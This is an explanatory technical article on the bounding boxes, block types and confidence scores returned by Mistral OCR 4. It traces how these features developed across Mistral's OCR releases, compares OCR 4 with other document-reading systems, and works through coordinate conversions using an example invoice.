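# Bounding boxes, block types and confidence scores in Mistral OCR 4

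## What is Mistral OCR 4, and what did earlier versions return?

Mistral OCR 4 is an AI model for optical character recognition (OCR), the task of turning an image of a page into machine-readable text. Mistral AI, a company based in Paris, released it on June 23, 2026. A computer stores a scanned letter as a grid of colored dots, so nobody can search it for a name or copy a sum from it until a program has worked out which dots form which characters.

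Some uses of OCR need only the text. A historian who wants every letter in an archive that mentions a certain ship can run OCR on all the letters and search the results. A program that pays a company's invoices needs more. It must distinguish the amount due from an order number and ignore the small print at the foot of the page, and it should stop and ask a clerk when a figure is smudged. The clerk will want to see the right spot on the scan. So the program needs the position of each piece of text, the kind of text it is, and how likely the reading is to be right. OCR 4 can return all of this along with the text.

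The name "Mistral OCR 4" covers two versions, OCR 4.0 and OCR 4.1. Mistral released 4.0 on June 23. It released 4.1 as a preview on July 16, made it generally available on August 31, and scheduled 4.0 to retire on September 30. News reports from the launch of "OCR 4" therefore describe 4.0, and the two versions differ in the scores they return.

### The basic terms, on one invoice

An invoice from a furniture supplier can serve as an example. A scan of the letter-size page at 200 dots per inch is 1,700 pixels wide and 2,200 pixels high. A logo and the heading "Invoice 2047" are at the top, with the customer's address below them. A table in the middle lists four items and ends with a total of 1,284.00. A signature is below the table, and a line of bank details runs along the bottom edge.

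The main output is the text in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings, lists and tables. For example, a number sign in front of "Invoice 2047" marks a heading, and vertical bars separate the cells of a table. The text appears in the order in which a person would read it, and a search engine or a language model can use it as it is. But the Markdown keeps none of the page's geometry and only part of its structure. The address and the bank details both come out as ordinary lines, although the address belongs to this one invoice and the bank details appear on every sheet the supplier sends.

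A *block* is one region of the page that the software treats as a unit. The invoice has six blocks: logo, heading, address, table, signature and bank details. Blocks in OCR 4 are roughly the size of a paragraph, and a table counts as one block however many cells it has.

The *bounding box* is the upright rectangle around a block, defined by its top-left and bottom-right corners. The table's top-left corner might be 150 pixels from the left edge and 900 from the top, and its bottom-right corner 1,550 pixels from the left and 1,500 from the top. A program can use those four numbers to draw a frame on the scan and show the clerk roughly where the total came from. The frame goes around the whole table because the cell with the total has no box of its own.

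The *block type* is one of thirteen labels that OCR 4 uses for the role a block plays. The invoice's heading would get the label "title", the address "text" and the bank details "footer". Another label marks signatures. A program that extracts amounts can go straight to the table. One that feeds a search engine can discard the footers so that repeated bank details don't clutter the results.

A *confidence score* is a number from 0 to 1 that the model attaches to its output, with higher numbers indicating more confidence in the reading. Suppose a coffee stain covers the 8 in an invoice total of 1,284.00, and the model reads 1,234.00. If it gives that figure 0.61 and the figures around it 0.99, a program can hold the invoice for a person to check. But the definition doesn't rule out a high score for a wrong reading, and if the model gives the wrong total 0.99, the payment goes out 50 short.

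### Five releases

Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists five OCR releases in a little over sixteen months. The first, Mistral OCR, came out on March 6, 2025, together with what Mistral called document understanding, which applies a language model to a document's contents. VentureBeat's *Mistral releases new optical character recognition OCR API claiming top performance globally* described the product as a way for organizations to prepare their documents for AI. Emails, images and similar files hold unstructured data, which does not fit neatly into a database.

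These early versions returned mainly Markdown. In its July 2025 documentation, Mistral AI said that the text kept the original's headings, paragraphs, lists and tables, even on pages with several columns, and that the output included some metadata about the document's structure.

By then OCR 2 had replaced the first model. Mistral dates it to May 22, 2025, while Google Cloud's *Mistral OCR (25.05)* gives May 14 as the release date. Mistral AI's *OCR* (2025), the model card for this version, describes a service for extracting "interleaved text and images", meaning that pictures keep their place in the text. OCR 2 also introduced annotations, in which the user defines fields such as "supplier" and "amount due" and gets them back filled in. In the OCR 4 service, the OCR result goes to a second model, the general-purpose language model Mistral Small 4, which fills in the fields in the form the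 user has set. Mistral sells this as Document AI. Such an annotation is one model's interpretation of what another has read, so a mistake in it can come from either.

Mistral AI's *Document AI OCR processor*, the service's main documentation page, still has a sample of OCR 2's output. Given a photograph of a parking permit from Palo Alto, California, OCR 2 returned a block of Markdown with lines such as "Total Due: $15.00", an empty list of images, and the photograph's height and width. A program can find the amount by searching for "Total Due", but it can't tell from this output where the amount appeared on the permit or whether the model had trouble reading it.

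OCR 3, released on December 18, 2025, added the option to return a page's header and footer in their own fields. It could also return tables separately from the rest of the text, in either Markdown or HTML. The choice of format matters for complicated tables because standard Markdown has no notation for a cell that spans several rows or columns. According to *mistral-document-ai-2512*, the OCR 3 page in Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, the HTML output keeps merged cells and layered column headings. OCR 3 also added a list of the hyperlinks on the page.

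The sample for OCR 3 comes from a 29-page machine-learning paper. The Markdown has a placeholder for each table and figure, and the tables and figures themselves are in separate lists. Each figure also has a bounding box. For example, one box has its top-left corner at (294, 222) and its bottom-right corner at (943, 635) on a page of 1,700 by 2,200 pixels. The tables and text have no coordinates.

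OCR 4.0, released in June 2026, was the first version that could return a list of all the blocks on a page, each with its bounding box, type and content. OCR 4.1 added confidence scores for individual blocks.

| Version | Release | Text and separate parts | Bounding boxes | Block types | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | March 6, 2025 | Markdown, with images | None for text | None | None on record |
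| OCR 2 | May 22, 2025 | As before, plus annotations | None for text | None | None on record |
| OCR 3 | December 18, 2025 | As before, plus separate tables, headers, footers and hyperlinks | Images only | None | None on record at release |
| OCR 4.0 | June 23, 2026 | As before, plus a list of blocks | Every block | Thirteen | Page and word |
| OCR 4.1 | July 16, 2026 (preview), August 31, 2026 (general) | As in 4.0 | Every block | Thirteen | Page, block and word |

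The table lists what each version could return. Much of this output is returned only on request, so by default a program still gets little more than Markdown.

### What was new in June 2026

According to Mistral's launch post, previous generations converted a page into clean text and tables, while OCR 4 returns a structured representation of the document. The Decoder's *Mistral's new OCR model beats competitors* reports that OCR 4, unlike earlier versions, "doesn't just pull raw text".

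In December 2025, OCR 3 was already sorting some parts of a page into four roles (image, table, header and footer). It had to recognize headers to put them in their own field, and tables and images to return them separately. It gave positions only for images. Markdown had also always carried some hints about roles, since a number sign marks a heading and a dash marks a list item.

OCR 4 extends both kinds of information to everything on the page. The same machine-learning paper shows the difference. Its pages carry the line "Published as a conference paper at ICLR 2022" (ICLR is a conference on machine learning). In the OCR 3 sample, where nobody had asked for headers separately, this line opens the Markdown of page after page and looks just like a paragraph of the article. The caption of a figure looks like a paragraph too. In the sample for OCR 4.1, the conference line is a block of type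 "footer" and the caption is a block of type "caption", and each has its box. (The newer sample puts the line at the bottom of the page and the older one has it at the top, so the newer one is probably an illustration of the format and not an actual reading.)

Bounding boxes and block types are new in OCR 4. In its documentation, Mistral AI restricts blocks to "OCR 4 or newer" and adds that older models accept the request but return an empty list. Mistral calls bounding boxes its most-requested capability. Microsoft's *mistral-ocr-4-0*, the catalogue page for OCR 4.0, describes paragraph-level boxes as "table stakes" for a company that wants to sell OCR to large businesses. The feature is new to Mistral's models, but customers expected it because they could get it elsewhere.

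Mistral's launch post said that downstream systems would now know how confident the model is "in each region", but according to the same post, OCR 4.0 produced scores only per page and per word. A page score doesn't distinguish between regions, and to use word scores for a block, a program must work out which words belong to it. OCR 4.1 added scores for each block about three weeks later. Its model card, Mistral AI's *OCR 4.1*, lists them with the boxes and labels among the version's main features.

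### When did confidence scores first appear?

The launch post lists confidence scores among the features that set OCR 4 apart, but Microsoft's page for OCR 4.0 dates them earlier. It lists boxes and block classification as new, and says that the model builds on "Q1 improvements (confidence scores, image bounding boxes)". Microsoft doesn't name the year, but it probably means the first quarter of 2026, since the model dates from June 2026. The scores would then have been added while OCR 3 was the current version.

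Mistral's changelog does not record when the setting for confidence scores was introduced. Its only entry on document processing for the first quarter of 2026, dated January 27, covers improvements to annotations and the lifting of an eight-page limit. In the first entry to mention confidence scores, dated July 16, Mistral AI announces that the setting "now supports" blocks, which implies that the setting already existed.

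Still, the June 23 entry suggests that Mistral did not introduce confidence scores that day. It covers the new list of blocks and even a small convenience in how a program specifies which pages to read, but it doesn't mention scores. The documentation also suggests this, since it gives a minimum version for separate tables, for headers and footers, and for blocks, but none for confidence scores.

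Changes to OCR may also appear in the release notes for Mistral's Python client, the package programmers install to call the service from Python. When the service gains a setting, the client has to gain it too, and the notes usually list such changes. NewReleases' *pypi mistralai 2.2.0rc1* (2026) reproduces the notes of March 30, 2026, which list dozens of items but none on OCR. The notes of April 10, in NewReleases' *pypi mistralai 2.3.2* (2026), and of April 30, in NewReleases' *github mistralai/client-python v2.4.4* (2026), have none either. Each set of notes covers only the changes since the previous release, and Mistral published many releases that spring, so the notes for other releases may still mention OCR changes.

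The sample code for confidence scores loads the client in a way introduced with the major new version of March 10, 2026, as NewReleases' *pypi mistralai 2.0.0* (2026) shows. The old parking-permit sample still loads it the earlier way. Mistral therefore wrote or revised the sample for scores after that change. This is only a weak clue to the debut date, because it fits the last weeks of March and June equally well.

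Page and word scores probably came before OCR 4, some time in early 2026, and were listed in the launch post alongside the features that were new. The only direct statement that they came earlier is a passing remark by Microsoft, and the exact date is unknown. When comparing OCR 4 with OCR 3, it is safe to credit OCR 4 with boxes and types for every block and version 4.1 with block scores, and to leave out page and word scores.

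### What Mistral has published about the model

Mistral describes OCR 4 as "a small, focused model" and says it runs in a single container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Enterprise customers that may not send their documents to an outside service can arrange with Mistral to run OCR 4 on their own machines. The model accepts images and PDF, Word, PowerPoint and OpenDocument files.

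In its launch post, Mistral says OCR 4 reads 170 languages in ten groups, but in the documentation it claims strong performance in "more than 40". The larger number may count every language the model supports and the smaller one only those it handles well, but Mistral does not explain the difference. Microsoft gave a figure of more than 25 for OCR 3.

Mistral calls OCR 4 "small", but its launch post and model card don't give the number of parameters, the adjustable values set during training, which is the usual measure of a model's size. Mistral often discloses this number for other models. For example, its general models Ministral 3B, 8B and 14B are named for their 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The launch post and model card also don't describe OCR 4's architecture or training data. Mistral states that every request runs "the same underlying OCR model", which suggests that OCR 4 is one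 model. The single container doesn't confirm this, since a container can hold several models that work in sequence, such as one that finds the blocks and another that reads them.

Microsoft's catalogue also lists limits of 128,000 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens for the model, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. Such limits are typical of models that generate text one token at a time, including vision-language models, which take images as input and write text. Microsoft listed the same limits for OCR 3, so they do not help explain how OCR 4 became able to return bounding boxes and block types.

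Mistral has also not released the weights, the trained parameter values that would let anyone run and examine the model. The company tends to announce weight releases, as it did in the changelog for Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026, but the entries for OCR 4.0 and 4.1 have no such notice. Outside researchers can therefore send the model pages and study its output, but they cannot examine how it produces a box, label or score.

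## How does a model find blocks, and which types does OCR 4 distinguish?

Mistral has not explained how OCR 4 finds the blocks on a page or chooses their labels. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts current OCR systems by how they work, but puts commercial products, including OCR 4, in a separate category because companies often disclose too little about how they work.

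Open models with published methods commonly use one of two designs. In one, a detector finds the regions of the page and a separate step reads them one by one. In the other, a single model writes the boxes, labels and words as one long text. The two designs make different kinds of errors, and OCR 4 could use either, so it is useful to know both kinds.

### A detector that draws regions and a model that reads them

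PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, an open system from the Chinese company Baidu, splits the work between two models and uses a small program to join their results (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

The layout detector, PP-DocLayoutV3, takes the whole page as input and returns a list of regions without reading the words. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the detector starts with a fixed number of empty slots and adjusts them against the image over several rounds. Each slot that matches a region ends up with a label, a box and a finer outline that follows the region's shape. The team trained the detector on about 38,000 pages where people had marked every region by hand, given it one of 25 labels and numbered it in reading order. The detector's use of a label such as "footnote" therefore depends on what those people counted as a footnote.

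The detector also works out the reading order, by comparing regions in pairs. For regions *i* and *j* it computes a score *S<sub>ij</sub>*, which is positive if *i* comes before *j*, and *S<sub>ji</sub>* is always the same number with the opposite sign. A standard function, the sigmoid σ, turns each score into a number between 0 and 1. The detector then adds up, for each region, how strongly all the others seem to precede it:

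*V<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> σ(*S<sub>ij</sub>*)

The region with the lowest sum comes first. Suppose the heading on the furniture invoice precedes the address with a value of 0.95 and the table with 0.98, and the address precedes the table with 0.90. The reverse comparisons are then 0.05, 0.02 and 0.10. The heading's sum is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, the address's is 0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05, and the table's is 0.98 + 0.90 = 1.88, so the order is heading, address, table.

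Next, the system cuts each region out of the page and passes the crop to the reader, a vision-language model with 0.9 billion parameters. The region's label determines whether the reader transcribes it as text, a table, a formula, a chart or a seal. Finally, the small program puts the pieces in order and writes them as Markdown or JSON (a standard text format for labeled data). It can also merge a table that continues on the next page.

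Many of this design's errors start with the detector, because the reader works only on the crops. If the detector misses the signature on the invoice, no later step can recover it. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) lists missed table boundaries, imprecise formula crops and wrong reading order as errors that the reader can't fully repair. A crop that ends one row too early would produce a table that looks complete but lacks its total. A table mislabeled as ordinary text can also lose its rows and columns.

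Tilted and curled pages also cause problems. *RT-DocLayout* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an upright rectangle around a slanted paragraph takes in parts of neighboring blocks, which can end up in the transcription. Its detector, built on the same design as PP-DocLayoutV3, uses the finer outlines to exclude those parts.

The RT-DocLayout paper also reports a test in which a good reader could not make up for a weak detector. Cui and colleagues combined several layout systems with the same four readers and scored the results on OmniDocBench v1.5, a benchmark for whole-page transcription with a maximum score of 100. With a small detector called DocLayout-YOLO, the best reader scored 87.3. With the layout step of a system called MinerU2.5, the worst reader scored 88.3 and the best scored 91.3.

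The reader can also be unstable. Zhang and colleagues found that shifting an image by a few pixels, or distorting it in ways that would not trouble a person, sometimes changed the output of PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 drastically. To find the worst cases, they ran every training sample through eight late versions of the model under 16 mild distortions, such as blur, noise and compression, and compared the 128 results for each sample. They used the least stable samples to find similar training data for version 1.6. In this design, the detector sets the edges of each crop, so a slightly misplaced box could change the recognized words as well as their position.

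### One model that writes boxes, labels and words

OvisOCR3, an open model from Alibaba with 0.8 billion parameters, has no separate detector. According to *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), it receives the page image together with a written instruction to return every region in reading order. The instruction specifies the form of each record and lists 24 permitted labels. It also sets the notation for each kind of content: HTML for tables, LaTeX (a notation for mathematics) for formulas, and Markdown for most other text. For the table on the invoice, the model's output would look something like this:

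```
{"bbox": [88, 409, 912, 682], "category": "table", "content": "..."}
```

The four numbers give the corners of the box on a scale from 0 to 999, whatever the size of the page. On the invoice scan, one step on this scale is about two pixels, so the box can't be more exact than that.

The model writes this text one token at a time, and each token depends on the image and the tokens before it. For each block, it writes the coordinates, then the label, then the words. The reading order takes no extra calculation because it is the order in which the model writes the blocks.

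Experiments on an older model of this kind, dots.ocr, suggest that learning to find blocks helps a model put them in order, but that learning to read doesn't help it find them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of *dots.ocr* on the same 116,000 page images, leaving out a different task each time. The version that never learned to predict boxes made about a third more reading-order errors on English pages than the full model (0.058 against 0.043, where 0 is perfect). The version that never learned to read was slightly better at finding blocks, with an F1 score of 0.832 against 0.822 for the full model. F1 combines the share of real blocks found with the share of reported blocks that are real. Li and colleagues argue that the small loss is worthwhile because reading pushes the model toward boxes around legible text, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

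A model that writes everything in one pass avoids cropping errors, but it has to keep track of its position through a very long text, and sometimes it gets stuck repeating the same text. *MORE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, shows dots.ocr repeating the column heading for a quarter of 1926–27 dozens of times in its output for a Russian-language table of statistics.

Such a model can also skip a block or make one up. A survey by Li and colleagues cites reports of fabricated text, nonexistent table rows and columns merged into one. The model olmOCR 2, for example, invented text when given a blank page because a bug had kept blank pages out of its training data. Fixing the bug and retraining the model did not change its benchmark scores, so the scores had not reflected the problem.

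*PaddleOCR-VL* (2025) cites this kind of error as a reason for using a separate detector, referring to unstable layouts and hallucinations, especially on pages with several columns or a mix of text and pictures. A separate detector reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the model that reads each crop also generates its text and can invent words. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) credits single models with avoiding hand-made connections between steps, but adds that they often perform noticeably worse on unfamiliar page templates and in languages with little training data.

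A model that writes everything in one pass can also output the right words with the wrong box, or the reverse. It always has the whole page as input, and nothing in its design forces the words in a record to come from that record's box. A model that reads a crop, by contrast, receives only what is inside the box. Someone who checks only the text will not notice a wrong box.

The two designs are close in overall accuracy. In July 2026, OvisOCR2's developers wrote that existing single models still lagged behind systems with a separate layout step. By October, OvisOCR3, a single model, had scored 96.74 on OmniDocBench v1.6. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, which has a separate layout step, had scored 96.33 in June.

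The little Mistral has said about OCR 4 fits both designs. Even if OCR 4 is one model, it could work in two steps like MinerU2.5, which first finds the regions on a reduced image of the page and then reads crops of them at full resolution. The score OCR 4.1 gives for a block's type could also come from either design, since a detector produces a probability for each label and a model that writes the label as text assigns a probability to each token.

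### The thirteen types

Mistral AI's documentation defines each block type in a line or two. The same list covers OCR 4.0 and 4.1. The examples in the last column are only illustrations.

| Type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `text` | A paragraph of body text | The customer's address on the invoice |
| `title` | A document title or a section heading | "Invoice 2047" |
| `list` | A bulleted or numbered list | Delivery conditions, one per bullet |
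| `table` | A table region | The four items and the total |
| `image` | An image region | The supplier's logo |
| `equation` | A mathematical equation | A formula on its own line in a paper |
| `caption` | A caption that goes with a figure or table | "Figure 1: Sales by region" |
| `code` | A block of program code | Ten lines of Python in a manual |
| `references` | A bibliography or references section | The works cited at the end of a paper |
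| `aside_text` | A sidebar, callout or other text in the margin | A tip in a box beside the main column |
| `header` | A page header | The chapter name at the top of each page |
| `footer` | A page footer | The bank details |
| `signature` | A signature region | The signature below the table |

Microsoft's list on its page for OCR 4.0 leaves out `aside_text` and has "paragraph" where Mistral has `text`. Microsoft presents its list as examples, so this is probably loose wording and not a difference between versions. A program that looks for blocks of type "paragraph" will find none if the output follows Mistral's documentation.

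The rules are clear enough for typical cases but leave many others open. A bibliography is often a numbered list, and the numbered clauses of a contract could count as a list, as paragraphs or as headings. A logo at the top of every page is both an image and part of the header. Titles and headers can also be hard to tell apart. Mistral AI's launch post, *OCR 4*, describes benchmark errors on pages where the header text was also the title. The people who label training pages need longer instructions for such cases. Mistral has not published any for OCR 4, so users can only find out how the model labels borderline cases by running it on their own documents.

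Each block has exactly one type, even when its content is mixed. In the sample for OCR 4.1, a list of two items is a single block, with a dash in front of each item. An equation block contains the formula in LaTeX. The rule for equations doesn't cover formulas in the middle of a sentence, but these probably stay in the surrounding paragraph, as they do in the older OCR 3 sample. A program that collects the `equation` blocks of a physics paper may therefore miss many of its formulas.

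### How blocks connect to tables and pictures

Two of the block types link to another part of the output. An `image` block has an `image_id` field, which contains the name of an entry in the page's list of images. In the sample, a block with the `image_id` "img-0.jpeg" corresponds to the entry of that name, and the Markdown has a placeholder with the same name where the figure belongs. A program can use the name to find the block's picture file or the figure's place in the text. The block's content is an empty string.

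A `table` block can have a similar field, `table_id`, that links to an entry in the list of tables. This link exists only when the program requests separate tables, because the list is otherwise empty. The sample has no table block, and the documentation doesn't specify whether the block's content repeats the table or is empty when the table is stored separately.

Captions have no such link to their figures or tables. In the sample, the caption "Figure 1" comes directly after its image in the list of blocks, so the match is clear. But many papers put captions below figures and above tables, so a caption that comes after an image and before a table could belong to either. A program would have to look for the word "Figure" or "Table" in the caption, or compare the caption's distance from each block on the page.

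### What the types leave out

OCR 4 distinguishes 13 block types, while PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 distinguishes 25. *ParseBench* (2026), a benchmark for document-reading systems, reproduces the instruction for dots.ocr 1.5, which has 11 types. The lists differ most in which kinds of content their makers chose to separate.

| Item on the page | Mistral OCR 4 | PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | dots.ocr 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
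| Document title and section heading | One shared type | Separate types | Separate types |
| Footnote | No type | Own type | Own type |
| Stamp or seal | No type | Own type | No type |
| Chart | No type of its own | Own type | No type of its own |
| List | One type for the whole list | No type | One type for each item |
| Program code | Own type | "Algorithm" | No type |
| Signature | Own type | No type | No type |
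| Form field or checkbox | No type | No type | No type |

The shared `title` type makes it harder to outline a document. In a 40-page report, the report's title and the headings of its chapters and smallest subsections may all be `title` blocks, and nothing in the block gives the level. The Markdown can help, because the number of `#` signs before a heading normally shows its level. In the sample, the paper's title has one `#` in the Markdown, but the `title` block contains only the words. A program can look up those words in the Markdown and count the signs, but the levels are not always sensible. In the OCR 3 sample, the paper's title has one sign and "1 Introduction" has two, but "Abstract", which comes between them, has six.

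The lack of a footnote type is a more serious gap because the documentation doesn't say which type footnotes get instead. `text`, `footer` and `aside_text` are all plausible, since a footnote is body text in small print at the bottom of the page or, in some layouts, in the margin. If a contract footnote excludes certain damages from the supplier's liability and OCR 4 labels it `footer`, a search program that discards footers to remove page numbers and bank details will also discard the exclusion.

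Similarly, OCR 4 has no separate type for stamps, so a program can't select them by type. "PAID" in red ink across an invoice could come back as an image, as text or as part of the block underneath. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 does have a type for stamps, and its reader has a special task for them because seals often have curved lettering on a busy background.

Forms are the hardest case. To use a completed form, a program must match each answer to its question, such as a date to "Date of birth", and know which boxes are ticked. OCR 4 has no block type for fields or checkboxes, and it doesn't link questions to answers. Microsoft advertises better detection of boxes, labels and handwritten entries on forms, but this concerns what the model can read, and it still returns the results as paragraphs, lists or tables.

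Mistral handles this with the annotation service in Document AI. According to Mistral AI, the model that fills in the user's fields receives the OCR text in Markdown and the first eight images extracted from the document. It does not receive the list of blocks. The model therefore can't detect a tick that is missing from the Markdown unless the tick appears in one of those eight images.

### What a signature block means

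A `signature` block marks a region that contains a signature. Its content is the name if OCR 4 can read it, or an empty string if the handwriting is illegible. A program that removes blocks without text would therefore remove illegible signatures along with pictures.

Microsoft suggests using the label to evaluate signatures as "true/false", but "true" only means that the model found something that looks like a signature. It could be genuine, a forgery, or a pasted image, since all three can look the same on a scan. The result can be "false" because nobody signed or because the model missed the signature. The documentation doesn't cover how an empty line marked "Sign here" is handled.

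The name in the block doesn't prove identity either. If the content is "M. Keller", the model has read those letters in the ink, but the page image can't show whether a person called Keller wrote them or whether Keller had the authority to sign for the company.

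## How does OCR 4 say where a block is?

OCR 4 gives two corners of a block's bounding box as four whole numbers: `top_left_x`, `top_left_y`, `bottom_right_x` and `bottom_right_y`. Each x value is the distance from the left edge of the page, and each y value is the distance from the top edge. In Mistral AI's sample for OCR 4.1, the box around the title of the machine-learning paper runs from (240, 180) to (1460, 260).

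The title is therefore 1,220 pixels wide and 80 pixels high. These pixels are measured on an image that the service makes of the page. The user's own copy may be a different size, so each page in the response also has a `dimensions` entry. In the sample, the image is 1,700 pixels wide and 2,200 high, at 200 dots per inch (dpi), like the letter-size scan of the furniture invoice. AI/ML API's *Mistral OCR 4*, a reseller's reference page for OCR 4.0, defines the dimensions as those of the PDF page's "screenshot image". The French government's Albert API, which runs on a document pipeline from Mistral AI, defines them the same way.

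The size of the page image can vary from page to page. An example response that AI/ML API published for an early Mistral OCR model has a page of 1,575 by 1,970 pixels. A program that assumes 1,700 by 2,200 for every document will sometimes draw its boxes in the wrong place, so it should read the dimensions for each page. It also needs the page number, which is stored with the page and not with the block. Mistral counts pages from 0, so a block on the tenth page is listed under page 9.

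### From page pixels to a PDF or a screen

To highlight the title in the original PDF, a program has to change both the unit and the starting point. PDF files measure length in points, and a point is 1/72 of an inch. At 200 pixels to the inch, one pixel is 72/200 = 0.36 points. The title's corners are then at (86.4, 64.8) and (525.6, 93.6), still measured from the top. But a PDF measures height from the bottom of the page, and a letter page is 792 points high, so the program must subtract:

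*x*<sub>PDF</sub> = *x* × 72 / dpi

*y*<sub>PDF</sub> = page height in points − *y* × 72 / dpi

The title's top edge is at 792 − 64.8 = 727.2 points and its bottom edge is at 792 − 93.6 = 698.4 points. Without the subtraction, the highlight would appear near the bottom of the page, just above the footer.

For display on a screen, it is easier to turn the coordinates into fractions of the page. The title starts at 240/1,700 = 0.141 of the page's width and 180/2,200 = 0.082 of its height. Multiplying the fractions by the width and height of the displayed page gives the right place at any zoom level. Nutrient's *Coordinate spaces*, the documentation of another document-processing service, works through the case of a letter page of the same pixel size in a window 850 pixels wide, where every coordinate is simply halved. The same title box then looks like this in each system:

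| System | Left | Top | Right | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, as OCR 4 returns them | 240 | 180 | 1,460 | 260 |
| PDF points from the top | 86.4 | 64.8 | 525.6 | 93.6 |
| PDF points from the bottom | 86.4 | 727.2 | 525.6 | 698.4 |
| Fractions of the page | 0.141 | 0.082 | 0.859 | 0.118 |
| Pixels in an 850-pixel window | 120 | 90 | 730 | 130 |

Fractions are also safer for photographs because they don't depend on the dpi value, which can be meaningless there. The photograph of a Palo Alto parking permit in Mistral's documentation is 1,806 by 3,210 pixels, and the response lists it at 200 dpi as well. At that resolution, the picture would be about 9 inches wide and 16 inches high, which is too large for a permit that sits on a dashboard. The response comes from OCR 2, but OCR 4 can't determine the true scale of a photograph either. Fractions also work for PDFs if the program multiplies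 them by the page's real width and height in points.

Some PDFs need a further correction, because the file's coordinates do not always start at the visible corner of a cropped page, and a page can be set to rotate for display. Word can break lines and pages differently on two computers, so the picture that Mistral makes of a page in a Word file may not match the page on the user's screen. Converting the file to PDF and sending the PDF avoids this.

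### A wrong guide and an invented sample

Noqta's *Mistral OCR 4* (2026), a developer guide published two days after the launch, correctly describes the coordinates as pixels in one passage, but a later passage wrongly calls them "normalized relative to page dimensions", which would make them fractions between 0 and 1. A programmer who followed the later passage would multiply the title's left coordinate, 240, by the page width and place the title's left edge 408,000 pixels to the right.

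The guide's code would probably fail before that. It reads the box from a `bounding_box` field and the words from a `text` field, but Mistral's documentation lists four separate fields for the corners and a `content` field for the words. Several competing services do return fractions, so the author may have had one of those in mind.

Mistral's own sample also has an oddity. The title's box ends 260 pixels from the top, but the box of the figure below it starts at 222, so they overlap in a strip 649 pixels wide and 38 pixels high. The figure has the same coordinates as in the older OCR 3 sample, even though it is on the paper's second page there and on the first page in the newer sample. Nearly all the other coordinates are multiples of ten. This is further evidence that the sample only illustrates the format.

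The sample is useful for practicing the arithmetic, but neither it nor the fineness of the scale shows how tightly real boxes fit. One pixel at 200 dpi is about an eighth of a millimeter, but a model can give a position to the nearest pixel and still be wrong by a centimeter. Only tests against boxes drawn by people can measure that error.

Boxes can also overlap because the content on the page overlaps. A stamp across a paragraph, for example, could produce two boxes that cover some of the same ink. A program that looks up the block a user clicked should therefore handle more than one match.

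### What a paragraph-sized box leaves out

Mistral describes the boxes as "paragraph-level", and the documented response for both OCR 4.0 and 4.1 has no box for a line, a word or a table cell. The main paragraph in the sample is 1,120 pixels wide and 380 high, and covers about 11% of the page. If a lawyer searches a scanned contract for the word "indemnity", a program can outline the paragraph that contains it, but the lawyer still has to find the word within that paragraph. Paragraph boxes are often precise enough to show the source of an answer, but they are too coarse for blacking out one name in a paragraph.

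OCR 4 can return a confidence score for every word, but not the word's position on the page. Each score comes with the word and its `start_index`, which gives the word's place in the Markdown text. Mistral AI's *Extract Data from Documents via Annotations*, a notebook of example code, uses this number to color doubtful words in a web version of the extracted text. To color the same words on the scan, the notebook would need their page coordinates.

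Tables have the same gap. When a program requests tables separately, the entry for each table contains its text and, on request, its word scores, but no cell positions. The text preserves the order of rows and columns, so a program can find the total on the furniture invoice in the last row. It could estimate each row's position from the table's box, but the estimate can be wrong if the rows differ in height. The invoice table's box runs from 900 to 1,500 pixels from the top. If the program assumes that the heading row, four items and total are equally high, each row is 100 pixels high, and it would frame the third item between 1,200 and 1,300. But if the first item's description takes up three lines, each line of the table is 75 pixels high and the third item starts at 1,275. The frame would then fall mostly on the second item, and a clerk checking the framed amount would check the wrong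 one.

Upright boxes can take in neighboring text when the page is tilted. If the sample paragraph were tilted by three degrees, one end of each line would be about 59 pixels lower than the other (1,120 × sin 3°), and the box would have to be about that much taller to hold the whole paragraph. The added height is more than the usual distance between two lines of print.

Each block has only one rectangle. A paragraph that starts at the bottom of one column and continues at the top of the next fits in a single rectangle only if the rectangle covers most of both columns. OCR 4 could instead return the two parts as separate blocks, but then a program has to join them to get the full paragraph. Mistral's documentation doesn't specify which OCR 4 does.

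### What Google, Amazon and Microsoft return

Microsoft calls paragraph-level boxes "table stakes" and "the #1 customer request" in a catalogue entry, which is sales copy for a model it resells. The "table stakes" claim does have some support, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft itself all sell services that return boxes, even for single words.

Google Cloud's *Enterprise Document OCR* describes a product in Google's Document AI range (Mistral also has a product called Document AI). The product finds blocks, paragraphs, lines and words by default, and single characters on request. Each line and word has one record that holds both its position and its confidence score. Google gives positions as corner points, both in pixels and as fractions of the page. In one sample, an empty checkbox has pixel corners from (11, 24) to (37, 56) and a confidence of 0.894. Checkbox detection is optional in this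 product, whereas OCR 4 has no block type for checkboxes. Google's list of what the product detects does not include table cells.

According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, its Textract service does return the location of cells, as well as tables, checkboxes, and the questions and answers on a form. Every item has an upright box and a polygon that follows its outline more closely, which helps with tilted pages. AWS also points programmers to example code that draws boxes around lines. Its sample entry for the word "Name:" has a confidence of 99.56 out of 100, which corresponds to 0.9956 in Mistral's output.

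Textract's boxes need converting before anyone can compare them with OCR 4's. AWS defines a box by its left edge, top edge, width and height, all as fractions of the page. In AWS's example, a box that starts 350 pixels from the left on a page 700 pixels wide has a left value of 0.5. In this format, the title in Mistral's sample would have a left value of 0.141, a top value of 0.082, a width of 0.718 and a height of 0.036. A company that moves from Textract to OCR 4 must change the unit and replace the width and height with a second corner.

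Microsoft's own service, Azure Document Intelligence, has a read model that detects and locates paragraphs, lines and words, among other things (*Document Intelligence read model*). A second model, for layout, also detects tables and gives some paragraphs a role such as title, section heading or page number, much like Mistral's block types. Microsoft's format allows a list of regions for each paragraph, so a paragraph in two parts doesn't have to fit into one rectangle.

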